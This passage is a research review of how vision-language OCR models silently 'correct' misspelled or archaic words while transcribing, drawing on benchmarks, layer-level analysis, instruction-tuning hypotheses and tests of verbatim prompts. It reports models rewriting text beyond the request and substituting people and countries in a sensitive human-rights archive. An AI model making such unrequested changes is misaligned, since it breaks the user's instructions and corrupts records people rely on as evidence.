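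They applied this to errors on 90 scanned pages of Ancient Greek. When olmOCR-2-7B wrote a different Greek word from the one on the page, the median gain was 0.17, compared with 1.40 for small slips such as a wrong accent, so these wrong words came largely from the prior. This fits FaithC4, where olmOCR had the largest share of rewrites among its errors. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the median gain was higher for wrong words (1.97) than for small slips (1.30), so its wrong words depended more on the image. The difference was not statistically reliable for a third model, Qwen3-VL-2B. In Arabic, all three models had a lower median gain for wrong words than for small slips.

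Karamolegkou and colleagues warn against attributing all of these errors to one cause. When a model transcribes a fluent but wrong word, it may have relied on its prior, or it may have misread the page and happened to produce a real word.

### When the image carries less detail

According to the third row of the table, the prior should have more influence when the image is poorer. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek-OCR, a model that compresses a page into a small number of *vision tokens*, the lists of numbers that its language model receives in place of the picture. Users can choose how strongly it compresses. The researchers replaced key words in the text of 112 English pages with absurd but similar-looking ones, such as *breadflutter* for *butterfly*. The replacements lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points in the mode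 with the fewest vision tokens, 3.7 in the middle mode and 0.6 in the most detailed of the three.

More detail helped less with misspellings. When the researchers swapped two letters in 10% of the words, accuracy fell by 9.9, 7.2 and 4.2 points in the same three modes. In one example, the model turned *ayreadl* into *already*. Better images should therefore reduce silent correction, but this test gives no reason to expect them to end it.

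On pages of random letters, accuracy was about 20% in the most compressed mode and only 62% even in the most detailed mode. Random letters remove the help of the prior, but they also require output unlike nearly anything the model learned to produce. Liang and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that most of the model's normal accuracy under compression comes from guessing rather than reading.

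*State-Conditioned Visual Evidence Retrieval for Fine-Grained Perception in Document Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a single case in which a model wrote a plausible word where the text in the image contained an error. After the researchers added a component that retrieves visual detail during generation, the output matched the text in the image.

### Do rare spellings suffer from being split up?

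The language model inside a VLM usually writes *subword tokens*, which are common words and pieces of words from a fixed list. *Ancient* is probably a single token in most models, while *antient* may need two, perhaps *ant* and *ient*. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) counts 22 different tokens in a short list of ordinary variants of one word, and the model has to learn that they are all related.

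A rare spelling may be split into more tokens than a common one, but the split doesn't by itself make the word less probable. If a model gives *ant* a probability of 0.9 and then gives *ient* 0.98, the whole word gets 0.88, making it as likely as a single token with that probability. The split would matter only if the model had learned the sequence badly, which is plausible for a spelling it has rarely seen. Each extra token is also another point at which the model can switch to a more familiar ending.

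No one seems to have tested whether old spellings that split into more tokens are harder to transcribe, so this remains a hypothesis. The related evidence is mixed:

- Some language models know little about the letters inside their own tokens. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), LLaMA3-8B spelled out 94.41% of single tokens correctly and Amber-6.7B only 58.86%.
- Models can read text in unusual pieces. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct scored 77.8% on a Chinese knowledge test with normal tokens and 74.2% when the researchers split the text into single characters. Transcription, however, requires writing the pieces.
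- Models that work with single bytes, which roughly correspond to letters in English, did consistently better than subword models on two tests of reading text in images, according to *Byte Language Models* (2026). Those tests don't single out old or rare spellings.

The most relevant result counts against the hypothesis. *CUTE* (2024) tested text-only models on small letter tasks, using both real words and random strings, which split into more tokens. The models did as well or better on the random strings in every task except putting a string together from its separate letters, which is the task most like transcription. *CUTE* suggests that they did worse on random strings in that task because they are biased toward producing real words. If so, the difficulty comes from the language prior rather than the number of tokens.

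### Inside one small model

Lee and colleagues looked for the point at which a rewrite arises inside Qwen3-VL-4B, one of the models they tested on FaithC4. Like other language models, it passes its input through a stack of layers, 36 in this case, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. The experiment went as follows:

1. They picked one word at random on each of 500 English pages and highlighted it in yellow. Each page had an unaltered version and versions with the word scrambled, changed to look-alike letters, or replaced with random letters.
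2. They asked the model to name the highlighted word and write nothing else.
3. At ten of the layers they took the internal values at the last point before the answer, and measured how similar these were for the altered and unaltered versions of the page. A similarity of 1 means that the values point in the same direction, so the alteration has made no difference.
4. They also measured *attention*, the weight the model gives to each part of its input, on the patches of the image that contain the word.

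The alterations made almost no difference in the early layers. Similarity stayed above 0.999 up to layer 12, then began to fall, and was lowest at the final layer. The table gives the final similarity for each kind of alteration. The attention column shows how much weight the altered word received at layer 32, near the end of the stack, relative to the unaltered word.

| Alteration | Copied exactly | Rewritten as the original word | Similarity at the final layer | Attention to the word |
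|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | 69.2% | 4.9% | 0.602 | 1.93 times |
| Look-alike letters | 62.8% | 6.0% | 0.469 | 1.68 times |
| Random letters | 76.2% | 0% | 0.321 | 1.13 times |

Bayes' rule explains the zero. A string like *xkpmewqi* shares no letters with *standard*, so the image is overwhelming evidence against the original word, and no prior can outweigh it. A scrambled word still has all the right letters, mostly near the right places, so the image is weaker evidence against the original.

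The model rewrote some scrambled words even though its attention to them nearly doubled. Attention controls how much information the model takes from a part of the image, but a later calculation turns that information into a word, and the prior affects that calculation too. In the worked example, a closer reading might raise the image's odds from 20:1 to 40:1, and the model would still write *ancient*.

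Lee and colleagues' figures don't quite establish their conclusion that the model detects the alteration and rewrites the word anyway. The near-doubling of attention is an average over all scrambled words, and the model rewrote only about one in twenty of them. When the researchers sorted the words by similarity, the group with nearly all the rewrites received about a quarter less attention than the group whose values had changed most. The rewritten words may therefore have received less extra attention than the rest.

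### How strongly similarity predicts a rewrite

The similarity analysis covers 409 scrambled words, of which the model rewrote 20. Lee and colleagues divided the words into four equal groups by how much their internal values had changed. The two groups with the most change contained no rewrites, the next contained one, and the group with the least change contained the other 19.

The paper gives the rewriting rate in that last quarter as 4.66%, but that figure comes from dividing the 19 rewrites by roughly the whole set of 409 words. A quarter of the set is about 102 words, so the rate was about 19%. The link between similarity and rewriting is therefore much stronger than the paper reports.

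Lee and colleagues measured the model's internal values at the last layer, immediately before it starts its answer. If the model is about to write *problem* for both versions of a page, its values at that point will be similar for that reason, so the measurement may partly reflect the coming answer. It therefore doesn't show that similarity causes rewriting. To show a cause, researchers would have to change the internal values and see whether the output changes.

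The average similarities also fit the explanation imperfectly. Look-alike letters changed the values more than scrambling did, but led to slightly more rewrites. Some of those rewrites may have been misreadings of similar shapes.

Naming a highlighted word is a different task from transcribing a page. Qwen3-VL-4B correctly copied only 69.2% of scrambled words when asked to name the highlighted one, but made errors on only 3.95% of scrambled words when transcribing whole pages. Asking for "the highlighted word" may make the model more likely to answer with a real word. Sometimes it answered with a prominent word from elsewhere on the page, such as *innovation* for a highlighted *Leonardo* in an article about innovation. Lee and colleagues attribute such answers to the alteration, but the model also gave an unrelated word for 2.8% of the unaltered words, compared with about 4% of the altered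 ones. In many of these cases, it may have failed to find the highlighted word. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and that others may work differently internally.

### Short words and long words

The model rewrote short scrambled words most often:

| Letters in the word | Scrambled words | Rewritten | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66 | 5 | 7.6% |
| 5 | 72 | 6 | 8.3% |
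| 6 | 70 | 7 | 10.0% |
| 7 | 63 | 2 | 3.2% |
| 8 or more | 138 | 0 | 0% |

Scrambling a five-letter word moves at most three letters, because the first and last stay in place. A ten-letter word can have eight letters out of order, so it can look less like the original.

The counts are too small to place a clean cutoff exactly between seven and eight letters, as Lee and colleagues do. If the true rewrite rate for long words were 1%, a sample of 138 would still contain no rewrites about a quarter of the time. Long words may also still be rewritten in real documents, where a misspelling usually leaves most of the letters in order.

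### Model size

One might expect a larger model to read better and so rewrite less. Lee and colleagues ran nine model sizes from two Qwen families on the English pages. The last column of the table shows the rise in word error rate, averaged over the three kinds of alteration.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | WER on clean pages | Rise with scrambled words (points) | Average rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
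| Qwen3.5 | 0.8 | 0.39% | 1.80 | 1.63 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 | 0.42% | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.25% | 1.48 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 | 0.14% | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27 | 0.17% | 1.44 | 1.19 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 | 0.58% | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-VL | 4 | 0.29% | 2.04 | 1.93 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 | 0.17% | 1.52 | 1.37 |
| Qwen3-VL | 30 | 0.21% | 1.88 | 1.38 |

Accuracy on clean pages generally improved with model size, though in both families the largest model did slightly worse than the next largest. Sensitivity to altered words was lowest at 2 billion parameters in both families, rather than falling steadily with size. Lee and colleagues say sensitivity peaked at 4 billion, which is true of Qwen3-VL, but in Qwen3.5 the smallest model was the most sensitive.

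The differences between sizes may not mean much. Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate rises by 2.04 points for scrambled words in this test but by 3.31 points in the paper's main results, and that gap is larger than the gap between any two sizes of Qwen3-VL. The rise also comes mostly from errors on words that nobody altered, so the test doesn't show whether larger models rewrite more often or less often.

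An older test measured correction more directly. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which a model must repeat a sentence containing a small error, such as *prios* for *priors*. Small models usually repeated the error, while larger ones more often gave the corrected word a higher probability. The researchers suggest that larger models have stronger priors. The models received the sentence as text, so misreading an image can't explain the corrections.

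The trend began to reverse at the largest sizes in several families, but DeepMind's Chinchilla was the only one whose largest model did better than its smallest. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

In a VLM, greater size can increase or reduce silent correction, because a larger model may have a stronger prior and also get more information from the image. Lee and colleagues suspect that something like this explains their uneven results. Gemini-3-Flash rewrote none of the scrambled words on their English pages, so a model with extensive language training can still copy misspellings as written.

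## What instruction tuning contributes

A model like Gemini-3-Flash first learns to predict text, then learns to be an assistant through *instruction tuning*. In this stage, developers train the model on requests paired with good responses, often followed by training on human preferences. People often ask assistants to improve a text, such as an email or essay. According to the helpfulness hypothesis, models learn from these requests that users usually want clean text, so they correct the spelling even when someone asks only for a copy.

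The language prior makes *problem* likely because the word is common. On the helpfulness account, the model also leans toward *problem* because tuning has trained it to prefer tidy answers. Both effects produce the same word, so a silent correction doesn't reveal which one caused it. They call for different remedies, because a sharper image should weaken the influence of the prior but wouldn't change what the model has learned about what users want.

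### How tuning could teach correction

Instruction tuning can most simply teach a model to correct spelling through training examples whose transcriptions are already normalized. The original transcribers of FD-LEX, a collection of German pupils' writing, normalized the spelling. If a developer paired those transcriptions with the page images and the request "Transcribe this page", the model would learn to write *kommen* where the pupil wrote *komen*.

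Models that are not assistants and have no training in helpfulness can also silently normalize text. Whisper probably learned to write Swiss German as Standard German from subtitles, and the model that Clérice and colleagues trained to expand medieval abbreviations learned its respellings from published editions. Developers can also have a large VLM write the training transcriptions for a smaller model, which is cheaper than paying people. The smaller model then learns the larger one's corrections as if they were on the page, including any that result from the larger one's instruction tuning.

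Human raters could have a similar effect. In preference training, people compare two answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. A transcription with *prbolem* in it looks careless to a rater who doesn't check the image. But this works only if raters check rarely. Suppose those who check always choose the faithful copy, and those who don't check choose the tidy one 90% of the time. If *c* is the share of comparisons in which the rater checks, the tidy version wins most comparisons only when

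0.9 × (1 − *c*) > 0.5

which means that *c* must be below about 44%. The 90% is invented, and real answers usually differ in more than one word, so a single misspelling may not decide the comparison at all. Raters who checked most pages would train the model to copy faithfully.

Finally, instruction tuning may teach a model to read a misspelled word as the word the user intended. An assistant needs to understand that someone who asks for a *recipie* wants a recipe, and training on many such messages teaches it to ignore the misspelling. This helps the model answer requests, but it is the wrong behavior when the user wants a document copied, and a VLM uses the same network for both tasks.

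### What the developers ask for

Two companies have published detailed descriptions of how their models should behave, and both want models to consider intent. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) tells the assistant to look beyond the "literal wording" of a request to its purpose and situation, assume that users have goals and preferences like those of an average, reasonable person, and avoid trivial clarifying questions. An average person who photographs a page probably wants readable text, so a model that follows this guidance might correct *imploy* even for a historian who wants it left alone.

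OpenAI also has a rule against overstepping, which is much more relevant to spelling. When a user asks the assistant to translate, annotate or reformat a text, it "should not change any aspects of the text" that the user didn't ask it to change. Transcription isn't among the examples, but the rule presumably applies to it too.

In the rule's example, a developer asks the assistant to add type labels to a short function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function wrongly returns zero for a list of positive numbers because it starts its search from zero. The assistant should add the labels without fixing the bug. If the developer asked for the code alone, it should return only that. In a chat, it should also point out the bug below the code, roughly as an editor marks an error with *[sic]* or a footnote.

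OpenAI lets a model drop a guideline because of hints in the context, but only an explicit request can override the rule against overstepping. A model therefore shouldn't correct spelling just because it guesses that the user would like it tidier. This is in some tension with the advice on intent, since under the same rule the assistant should address implied wishes within reason.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, released in January 2026, takes a similar position in more general terms. It says Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". Offering only one word to someone who asks for "a word that means happy" is too literal, because they may want several to choose from. If someone asks for an essay to flow better, they probably don't want its content changed, so rewriting the content is too liberal. When Claude notices other bugs while fixing a requested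 one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them.

Anthropic also wants Claude to respect standards that users don't mention, such as the programming language they are already using. An archivist might expect a transcription to keep the original spelling, while an office worker with a scanned memo might expect corrections. In this guidance, Anthropic doesn't specify which to assume when a user writes only "transcribe", but it does tell Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

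Under OpenAI's rule, a model tested on FaithC4 should have copied *prbolem* without comment, because Lee and colleagues asked for the document text only. GPT-5.4-mini nevertheless restored about 0.8% of the scrambled words. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow its guidelines, and Anthropic says the same of Claude. If instruction tuning does cause silent correction, it looks like a side effect the developers didn't want.

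Anthropic reports that training Claude in even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of what it is. A model that spends much of its training polishing people's prose could plausibly carry the habit over to copying in a similar way. But Anthropic's example concerns character, and it doesn't show whether spelling habits also spread. Anthropic worries that a rule to always recommend professional help could teach Claude to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

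### Rewriting without a request

In FaithC4, systems that receive little or no request don't reliably rewrite less, although they should if models rewrite words to satisfy a request. LightOnOCR-2 receives only an image, with no text prompt, so its rewrites can't come from misjudging what a request meant. Yet rewrites made up more than half of its errors on scrambled words. The share was much lower for PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, whose whole prompt is "OCR:".

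The other high share belongs to olmOCR-2, also a document specialist. Gemini-3-Flash, a general assistant, rewrote none of roughly 20,000 altered words, an estimate based on an average of about 44 per English page in the scrambled set. Extensive training as an assistant evidently doesn't always lead to rewriting, at least on clean printed pages. The larger Gemini 3 Pro did modernize some spellings in old handwriting, where letters are more ambiguous.

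This counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, but less strongly when rewrites are measured as a share of all scrambled words instead of errors. The average is then 1.4% for the eight general-purpose models and 1.0% for the five OCR-specialized ones. Without InternVL3.5-4B, the general-purpose average falls to 0.9%, so which group looks worse depends on one model. An archivist can infer very little about how often a system will rewrite from whether it is an assistant.

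Instruction tuning could still influence an OCR model that runs without a prompt. Developers can build an OCR model by training a general assistant further on documents, and the assistant's tendency to correct spelling can survive that training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still changed *imploy* to *employ* after Vesalainen and colleagues had trained it on diplomatic transcriptions. An OCR model could also learn to correct spelling from training text that a larger VLM wrote. To decide between these explanations for olmOCR-2 and LightOnOCR-2, researchers would need to compare the models' training transcriptions with the page images, including pages that contain misspellings. If the transcriptions keep *prbolem* wherever the page has it, corrected training text can't be the cause, but if they change it to *problem*, both models may have learned the correction from them.

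In another experiment, Lee and colleagues ran two Qwen models on FaithC4 with "thinking" switched on, which allows a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Qwen3-VL-4B produced no reasoning, and Qwen3.5-4B produced only empty reasoning blocks. This is slight evidence that the models don't deliberate over whether the user wants typos fixed. It rules out only written deliberation, because a habit learned in tuning could operate without any written reasoning.

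### Models asked to correct spelling

If models silently corrected spelling as a service, one would expect them to do it well on request. ReViCo, the benchmark that Liang and Zhang published in September 2025, tests this on photographs of spelling errors in Chinese and English. People actually made these errors, such as *quite* for *quiet*, unlike the scrambled words in FaithC4. Three volunteers searched the web for images with errors and labelled each wrong word with its correct form. Liang and Zhang added error-free images from an existing collection.

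The English prompt told the model to act as a spelling correction tool, check every word, and either list each misspelled word with its correction or report no errors. The table gives results for several of the models, all from 2024 or 2025, with both languages combined. An image counts as fully corrected only if the model fixed every error and changed nothing else.

| Model | Images with errors that it flagged | Flagged images that really had errors | Images with errors that it fully corrected |
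|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.1% | 98.7% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 48.1% | 96.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.4% | 93.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 70.0% | 22.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.4% | 89.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73.3% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 67.7% | 55.8% | 5.1% |

On a sample of 50 images with errors, people fully corrected 41 and GPT-4o corrected 16. Only two people took part, one for each language, so the human figure is rough, but the gap is large. A dictionary isn't enough to correct some of the errors. On a bakery sign asking customers to use *tongs*, for example, the word is misspelled as *tongues*, which is also a real word.

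InternVL3.5-4B restored 4.8% of the scrambled words in FaithC4, more than any other system, although it had not been asked to correct anything. It performed very poorly in ReViCo, where correction was the whole task, properly correcting only 6.2% of the errors at the word level. The pages and misspellings differ too much for an exact comparison, but if the model's silent corrections came from a skill it applies for the user's benefit, an explicit request should have led it to correct a much larger share of the errors.

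Silent correction may itself be one reason for the poor scores. A model that reads a printed *recieve* as *receive* has no misspelling to report, and ReViCo would record this as a missed error. GPT-4o reported no error in about half of the images that had one, but ReViCo doesn't show how many of those the model misread in this way and how many it read correctly but failed to recognize as wrong.

In a second experiment, Liang and Zhang asked each model to write out all the text in the image before correcting it. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, this raised the F1 score for correcting single words from 33.1 to 45.0, which suggests that models had accurately read at least some of the errors they missed earlier. If the model had normalized every misspelling while writing out the text, the extra step would probably have hidden errors. The smallest models got worse, and Liang and Zhang think that mistakes in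 the written-out text caused this.

### Editing more than necessary

ReViCo also shows that some models correct too much. Three in ten of the images that Claude Sonnet 4 flagged had no errors, and for Qwen2.5-VL-3B the share was slightly more than half. GPT-4o flagged almost no clean images. These figures depend partly on how many clean images the benchmark contains, but every model was tested on the same mix. If instruction tuning made all assistants equally likely to correct, they shouldn't differ this much.

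Other systems also alter words that need no change when they are asked to edit. This happened with models that standardized dialect text and with Gemini 3 Pro when it corrected transcriptions of Latin court records. These results make it more plausible that a model would tidy a text it was only asked to copy, but a model may well behave differently when it has not been asked to edit.

### A test that would separate the causes

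Some models trained only to predict text, such as Chinchilla, tended to correct sentences in the repetition test by McKenzie and colleagues, so the prior can be enough to cause correction without instruction tuning. Instruction tuning may still add to the effect, but FaithC4 can't show whether it does because it includes no *base model*, a version from before instruction tuning, to compare with a tuned one. Comparing Gemini with olmOCR doesn't help much because they differ in size, training text, image encoder and nearly everything else.

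The missing control is a base model and a tuned model from the same developer with the same design. Developers of open models sometimes release both. A test could go like this:

1. Give both versions the same few pages with faithful transcriptions as examples, because a base model may not understand a plain request to transcribe.
2. Show both a new page with a scrambled word, together with the correct transcription of everything before that word.
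3. Measure the probability that each version assigns to the form on the page and to the standard word.
4. Repeat the measurement without the image of the new page.

For a page with *prbolem*, the lean toward correction is

*s* = log P(*problem* | image, text so far) − log P(*prbolem* | image, text so far)

and the contribution of tuning is *s* for the tuned model minus *s* for the base model. Suppose the base model favours *prbolem* by 200 to 1 and the tuned model by only 40 to 1. Tuning has then made correction five times as likely relative to copying, although both models would still copy the word and a count of rewrites would show no difference. If the shift also appears without the image, tuning has changed what the model expects the text to say. If it appears only with the image, tuning has more likely changed how the model uses the page.

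Counting rewrites would still be worthwhile, because an archive has to use the words a model outputs, whatever their probabilities. FaithC4 has about 22,000 scrambled words in English, so even a rise in the rewrite rate from 1% to 2% would mean about 220 more rewrites. The researchers would also need to compare accuracy on clean pages, since instruction tuning often includes practice in reading documents and could reduce misreadings while increasing corrections.

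Comparing versions of a model saved between training stages would show more about where silent correction comes from. A jump in correction after training on example responses would suggest that the cause was cleaned transcriptions or the many requests for polished prose, while a jump after preference training would suggest that it was the raters. To isolate the effect of cleaned transcriptions, a developer could train two copies of one base model on the same pages, one with diplomatic text and the other with normalized text. Camps and colleagues did much the same for abbreviations in a single scribe's work.

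Until such a comparison is available for a current VLM, the helpfulness hypothesis is best treated as a possible contributor to silent correction, since the FaithC4 and ReViCo results can be explained without it. The part about cleaned training text has the best support, from systems such as Whisper and the abbreviation model, but it has the least to do with helpfulness. The idea that models infer a wish for clean text is easier to test, because it predicts that a user who asks for a faithful copy should get one. In the one FaithC4 experiment that tried this, an instruction to correct nothing reduced the damage from misspellings but did not remove it.

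## Whether telling a model to transcribe verbatim works

A *verbatim instruction* is a prompt to transcribe exactly what is written and correct nothing. It takes one sentence to add, so it is an obvious first remedy for silent correction. Lee and colleagues measured its effect by running two small Qwen models with and without it on the English pages of FaithC4, their benchmark of deliberately misspelled documents.

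Their ordinary prompt asked the model to extract all the text and output nothing else. The second prompt also warned that the document might contain typos, scrambled words or random characters, and told the model to transcribe everything "exactly as it appears" without fixing any words. The third run used the second prompt with the models' reasoning mode switched on. The last three columns show how many percentage points the word error rate (WER) rose when the page contained altered words.

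| Model | Prompt | WER on clean pages | Rise, scrambled | Rise, look-alike letters | Rise, random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Ordinary | 0.29% | 2.04 | 2.05 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Verbatim | 0.66% | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Verbatim, reasoning on | 0.29% | 1.21 | 1.52 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Ordinary | 0.25% | 1.48 | 1.63 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Verbatim | 0.34% | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
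| Qwen3.5-4B | Verbatim, reasoning on | 0.44% | 1.07 | 0.98 | 0.41 |

The instruction reduced the rise in WER from clean to altered pages in every case, by nearly half for Qwen3-VL-4B on scrambled words and by about a third elsewhere. These reductions overstate the benefit, because each rise is measured from clean pages under the same prompt, and both models made more errors on clean pages when given the instruction. Qwen3-VL-4B's total WER on scrambled pages fell by about a quarter, from 2.33% (0.29 on clean pages plus a rise of 2.04) to 1.73% (0.66 plus 1.07). On pages with random letters, its total fell by only a tenth, from 1.98% to 1.79%.

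Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many pages contain misspellings. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the instruction saved 0.60 points on a scrambled page and cost 0.37 points on a clean one. If *q* is the share of pages with misspellings as dense as FaithC4's, the instruction lowers the total number of wrong words only when

0.60 × *q* > 0.37 × (1 − *q*)

which means that *q* must be above about 38%. For Qwen3.5-4B the threshold is about 20%. This counts every wrong word equally, and a linguist might happily accept several visible misreadings to avoid one silent correction.

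The increase in errors on clean pages may also be smaller than it looks. Qwen3-VL-4B wrote no reasoning in the third run, so that run nearly repeated the second, yet its error rate on clean pages was back at 0.29%. Some of the increase to 0.66% could therefore be chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that reasoning adds little, but neither model wrote any, so the experiment didn't test the effect of reasoning.

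### Fewer errors, but not necessarily fewer corrections

Lee and colleagues measured WER in this experiment, not the share of altered words that the models restored to their standard spelling. In the main FaithC4 results, rewrites contributed only about 0.09 points to Qwen3-VL-4B's WER on scrambled pages. The instruction lowered total WER by 0.60 points, so most of the improvement must have come from reducing other kinds of error. The WER would be much the same whether the instruction eliminated every rewrite or none of them.

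The results with random letters support this. Random letters contain no recognizable word for a model to restore, yet the instruction still reduced the damage they caused by about a third. Perhaps the warning made strange strings less disruptive to the transcription of the surrounding words.

The second prompt also changed two things at once, adding a warning about the page's contents, which was accurate for the altered pages, and an instruction not to correct them. Testing a prompt with only the warning would show how much each part contributes. At its usual rate, Qwen3-VL-4B would restore roughly 270 of the scrambled English words, so a simple count would make it obvious if an instruction halved that number.

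### A verbatim instruction in a real archive

The Berrutti Archive holds over 3 million microfilmed pages, mostly typewritten reports that Uruguayan government agencies produced during the military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Investigators of human rights abuses use it as evidence. *When Low CER is Not Enough* tested 17 systems on 175 pages that Uruguay's national human rights institution had cleared for release. Four were traditional OCR systems, ten were OCR-specialized VLMs and three were general-purpose VLMs. All 17 run on local computers, because the archive as a whole is too sensitive to send to an outside company.

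The researchers used the same prompt for every system that accepted free prompting, and left fixed prompts as they were. In the shared prompt, they asked the model to keep the original spelling, accents, capitals, punctuation, abbreviations and hyphenation, and not to invent missing text.

The instruction "Do not correct or expand abbreviations" is ambiguous, since it could forbid all corrections or only those to abbreviations. A person would probably infer from the request to preserve spelling that typing errors should stay, but the prompt never mentions them.

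Qwen 3.6, a general-purpose VLM, did best on a typical page. In reasoning mode, its median character error rate (CER) was 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for docTR, the best traditional system. Its mean CER was slightly worse than docTR's, 11.17% against 10.23%, because it failed badly on a small number of pages.

Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling *avejas* even in reasoning mode, but not *permamentes*. DocTR, which takes no instructions, showed no sign of correcting spelling, though it misread one of the four examples the researchers published.

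VLMs also ignored the rule against inventing text. Besides filling in an unreadable passage, some replaced people and countries with different ones, usually where the original was legible. These substitutions are more serious than correcting *avejas*, and they suggest that the problem is not only a misunderstanding about typing errors.

The evidence about spelling is qualitative. The researchers don't report how many misspellings the pages contain or how many each model corrected. The study shows that asking a model to preserve spelling doesn't prevent every correction. Because the researchers didn't run the models without that instruction, we can't tell whether the instruction reduced corrections.

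### Telling the model which letters to expect

A model may fail to preserve old spelling because it doesn't know which letters belong on the page. Levchenko tested whether more information helps, using three prompts on full pages from her eighteenth-century Russian books:

- The basic prompt said what kind of book the page came from and asked the model to preserve the original orthography.
- The English prompt with context added the book's title, year and publication details. It also listed old letters to preserve, including ѣ and ї.
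- The Russian prompt with context gave the same details and placed the typeface between Peter the Great's reform and the reform of 1918. Besides the letters to expect, it named some that should be absent, such as omega and little yus.

Since all three asked for the original spelling, the comparison shows the value of a more detailed instruction, not of having one at all.

With the Russian prompt, the models kept more of the books' old letters. Levchenko doesn't say how many more, but gives p < 0.001, meaning that a difference this large would occur less than one time in a thousand if the prompt had no effect. Archaic insertions fell by 45%, from 0.23 to 0.13 per document, but a fall that large would occur by chance about one time in five (p = 0.200).

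Levchenko concludes that it is harder for models to leave out letters from the wrong period than to keep letters from the right one. A simpler explanation is that the hard sign is far more common than archaic insertions. It ends a great many words on every page, so even a small improvement in keeping it is easy to detect. Archaic insertions occurred less than once in four documents, so the prompt may well have reduced them by nearly half without the test detecting it.

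The effect on overall accuracy differed between models. The Russian prompt lowered CER by up to 2 percentage points and WER by up to 3 for models such as Claude-3.5, Claude-3.7 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Error rates for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini changed less. The English prompt with context also listed the old letters but sometimes increased errors, so listing the permitted letters doesn't reliably help by itself.

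It isn't clear which part of the Russian prompt helped, because it differed from the English one in its language, its explanation of the period and its list of forbidden letters. Translating it into English would separate the effect of the language from that of the other two. The prompt's list of permitted letters could also be improved, since it offers *і* or *ї* as alternatives, which doesn't help when the models' most common error is to write *і* instead of *ї*.

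### Examples in the prompt

A user can also show the model a few lines with faithful transcriptions. El Jamiy, Msalek and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ATHAAR* with medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts, including 13 copies of one chapter by the eleventh-century astronomer al-Bīrūnī. In their prompt, they told models not to correct, normalize or modernize the text, to write vowel signs only where they were visible, and to skip illegible words. They compared results with no examples and with three examples.

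The examples made little difference to Gemini 3 Flash, whose CER fell by at most 1.5 points in any of the four comparisons. When the examples came from the same manuscript and scribe as the test lines, its CER stayed at 18.9%. In a separate trial with one to ten examples, the CER varied only from 14.1% to 15.1%, with no sign that more examples helped.

Adding examples could greatly raise or lower the error rates of small specialized models. The CER of Qari-OCR, which was trained for Arabic text, rose from 79%–101% without examples to 155%–253% with them. CHURRO-3B, which Semnani and colleagues trained on historical documents, improved from 120.3% to 63.9% on one set of manuscripts, which is still far too inaccurate to use. A model trained to transcribe a single image may handle several poorly.

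These scores don't show whether examples reduce normalization, because El Jamiy and colleagues didn't count it. Vowel signs would be a good place to look for it, since modern Arabic usually omits them. Gemini's WER was 124% and 87% on the two copies of al-Bīrūnī's chapter with the most vowel signs, and 32% on one with almost none. Gemini may have dropped the signs despite the instruction. It may also have misread them, or the handwriting in those two copies may be harder in other ways.

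### Newer and larger models

Newer models may follow a verbatim instruction more closely, but no one seems to have published a comparison of a large 2026 model's output with and without one. Researchers often give every model the same instruction instead, which is a fair way to compare models but can't show what effect the instruction has. *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (2026) used one prompt for all the VLMs, asking them to transcribe the text "exactly as written", so that the prompt wouldn't affect the ranking. *Impact of Iterative Fine-Tuning on Transcription Accuracy in Complex Historical Sanskrit Manuscripts* (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 an identical request for a diplomatic transcription.

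A benchmark run from August 2026 has the same limitation. Serif and Hindermann (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger relative of the model in FaithC4, on 12 images from a fifteenth-century German manuscript. They told it to keep all historical spellings, not to modernize or correct anything, and to follow the format of a sample transcription. The CER was 33.3% overall and 6.9% on one page whose output they record.

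On that page the model wrote *vnd* and *vff*, where modern German has *und* and *auf*. The sample in the prompt may partly explain these old spellings, since it contains *vnd*, although it doesn't contain *vff*. At least one error looks like a misreading. The model wrote *fach* where the sense calls for *sach* ("saw"), probably because it mistook a long *s* for an *f*. The CER of 33.3% is therefore a poor measure of modernization.

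Instructions to transcribe verbatim have had mixed results in individual cases with other models. One stopped GPT-4.1-mini from correcting a student's arithmetic, but Gemini 3 Pro modernized some spellings in historical English documents despite such an instruction.

### What an instruction can and cannot change

An instruction can settle questions that "exactly as written" leaves open, such as whether to keep abbreviations or how to represent a letter above the line. Serif and Hindermann told the model to leave abbreviations unresolved and to write a *u* with a small *o* above it as *uo*. The second rule is a normalization, but readers can allow for it because the prompt states it.

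An instruction can also change what the model expects the text to say. It can't add any detail to the image. The invented example of *antient* and *ancient* shows why an instruction might prevent some corrections and not others. Suppose it makes the model ten times less inclined to expect the modern spelling:

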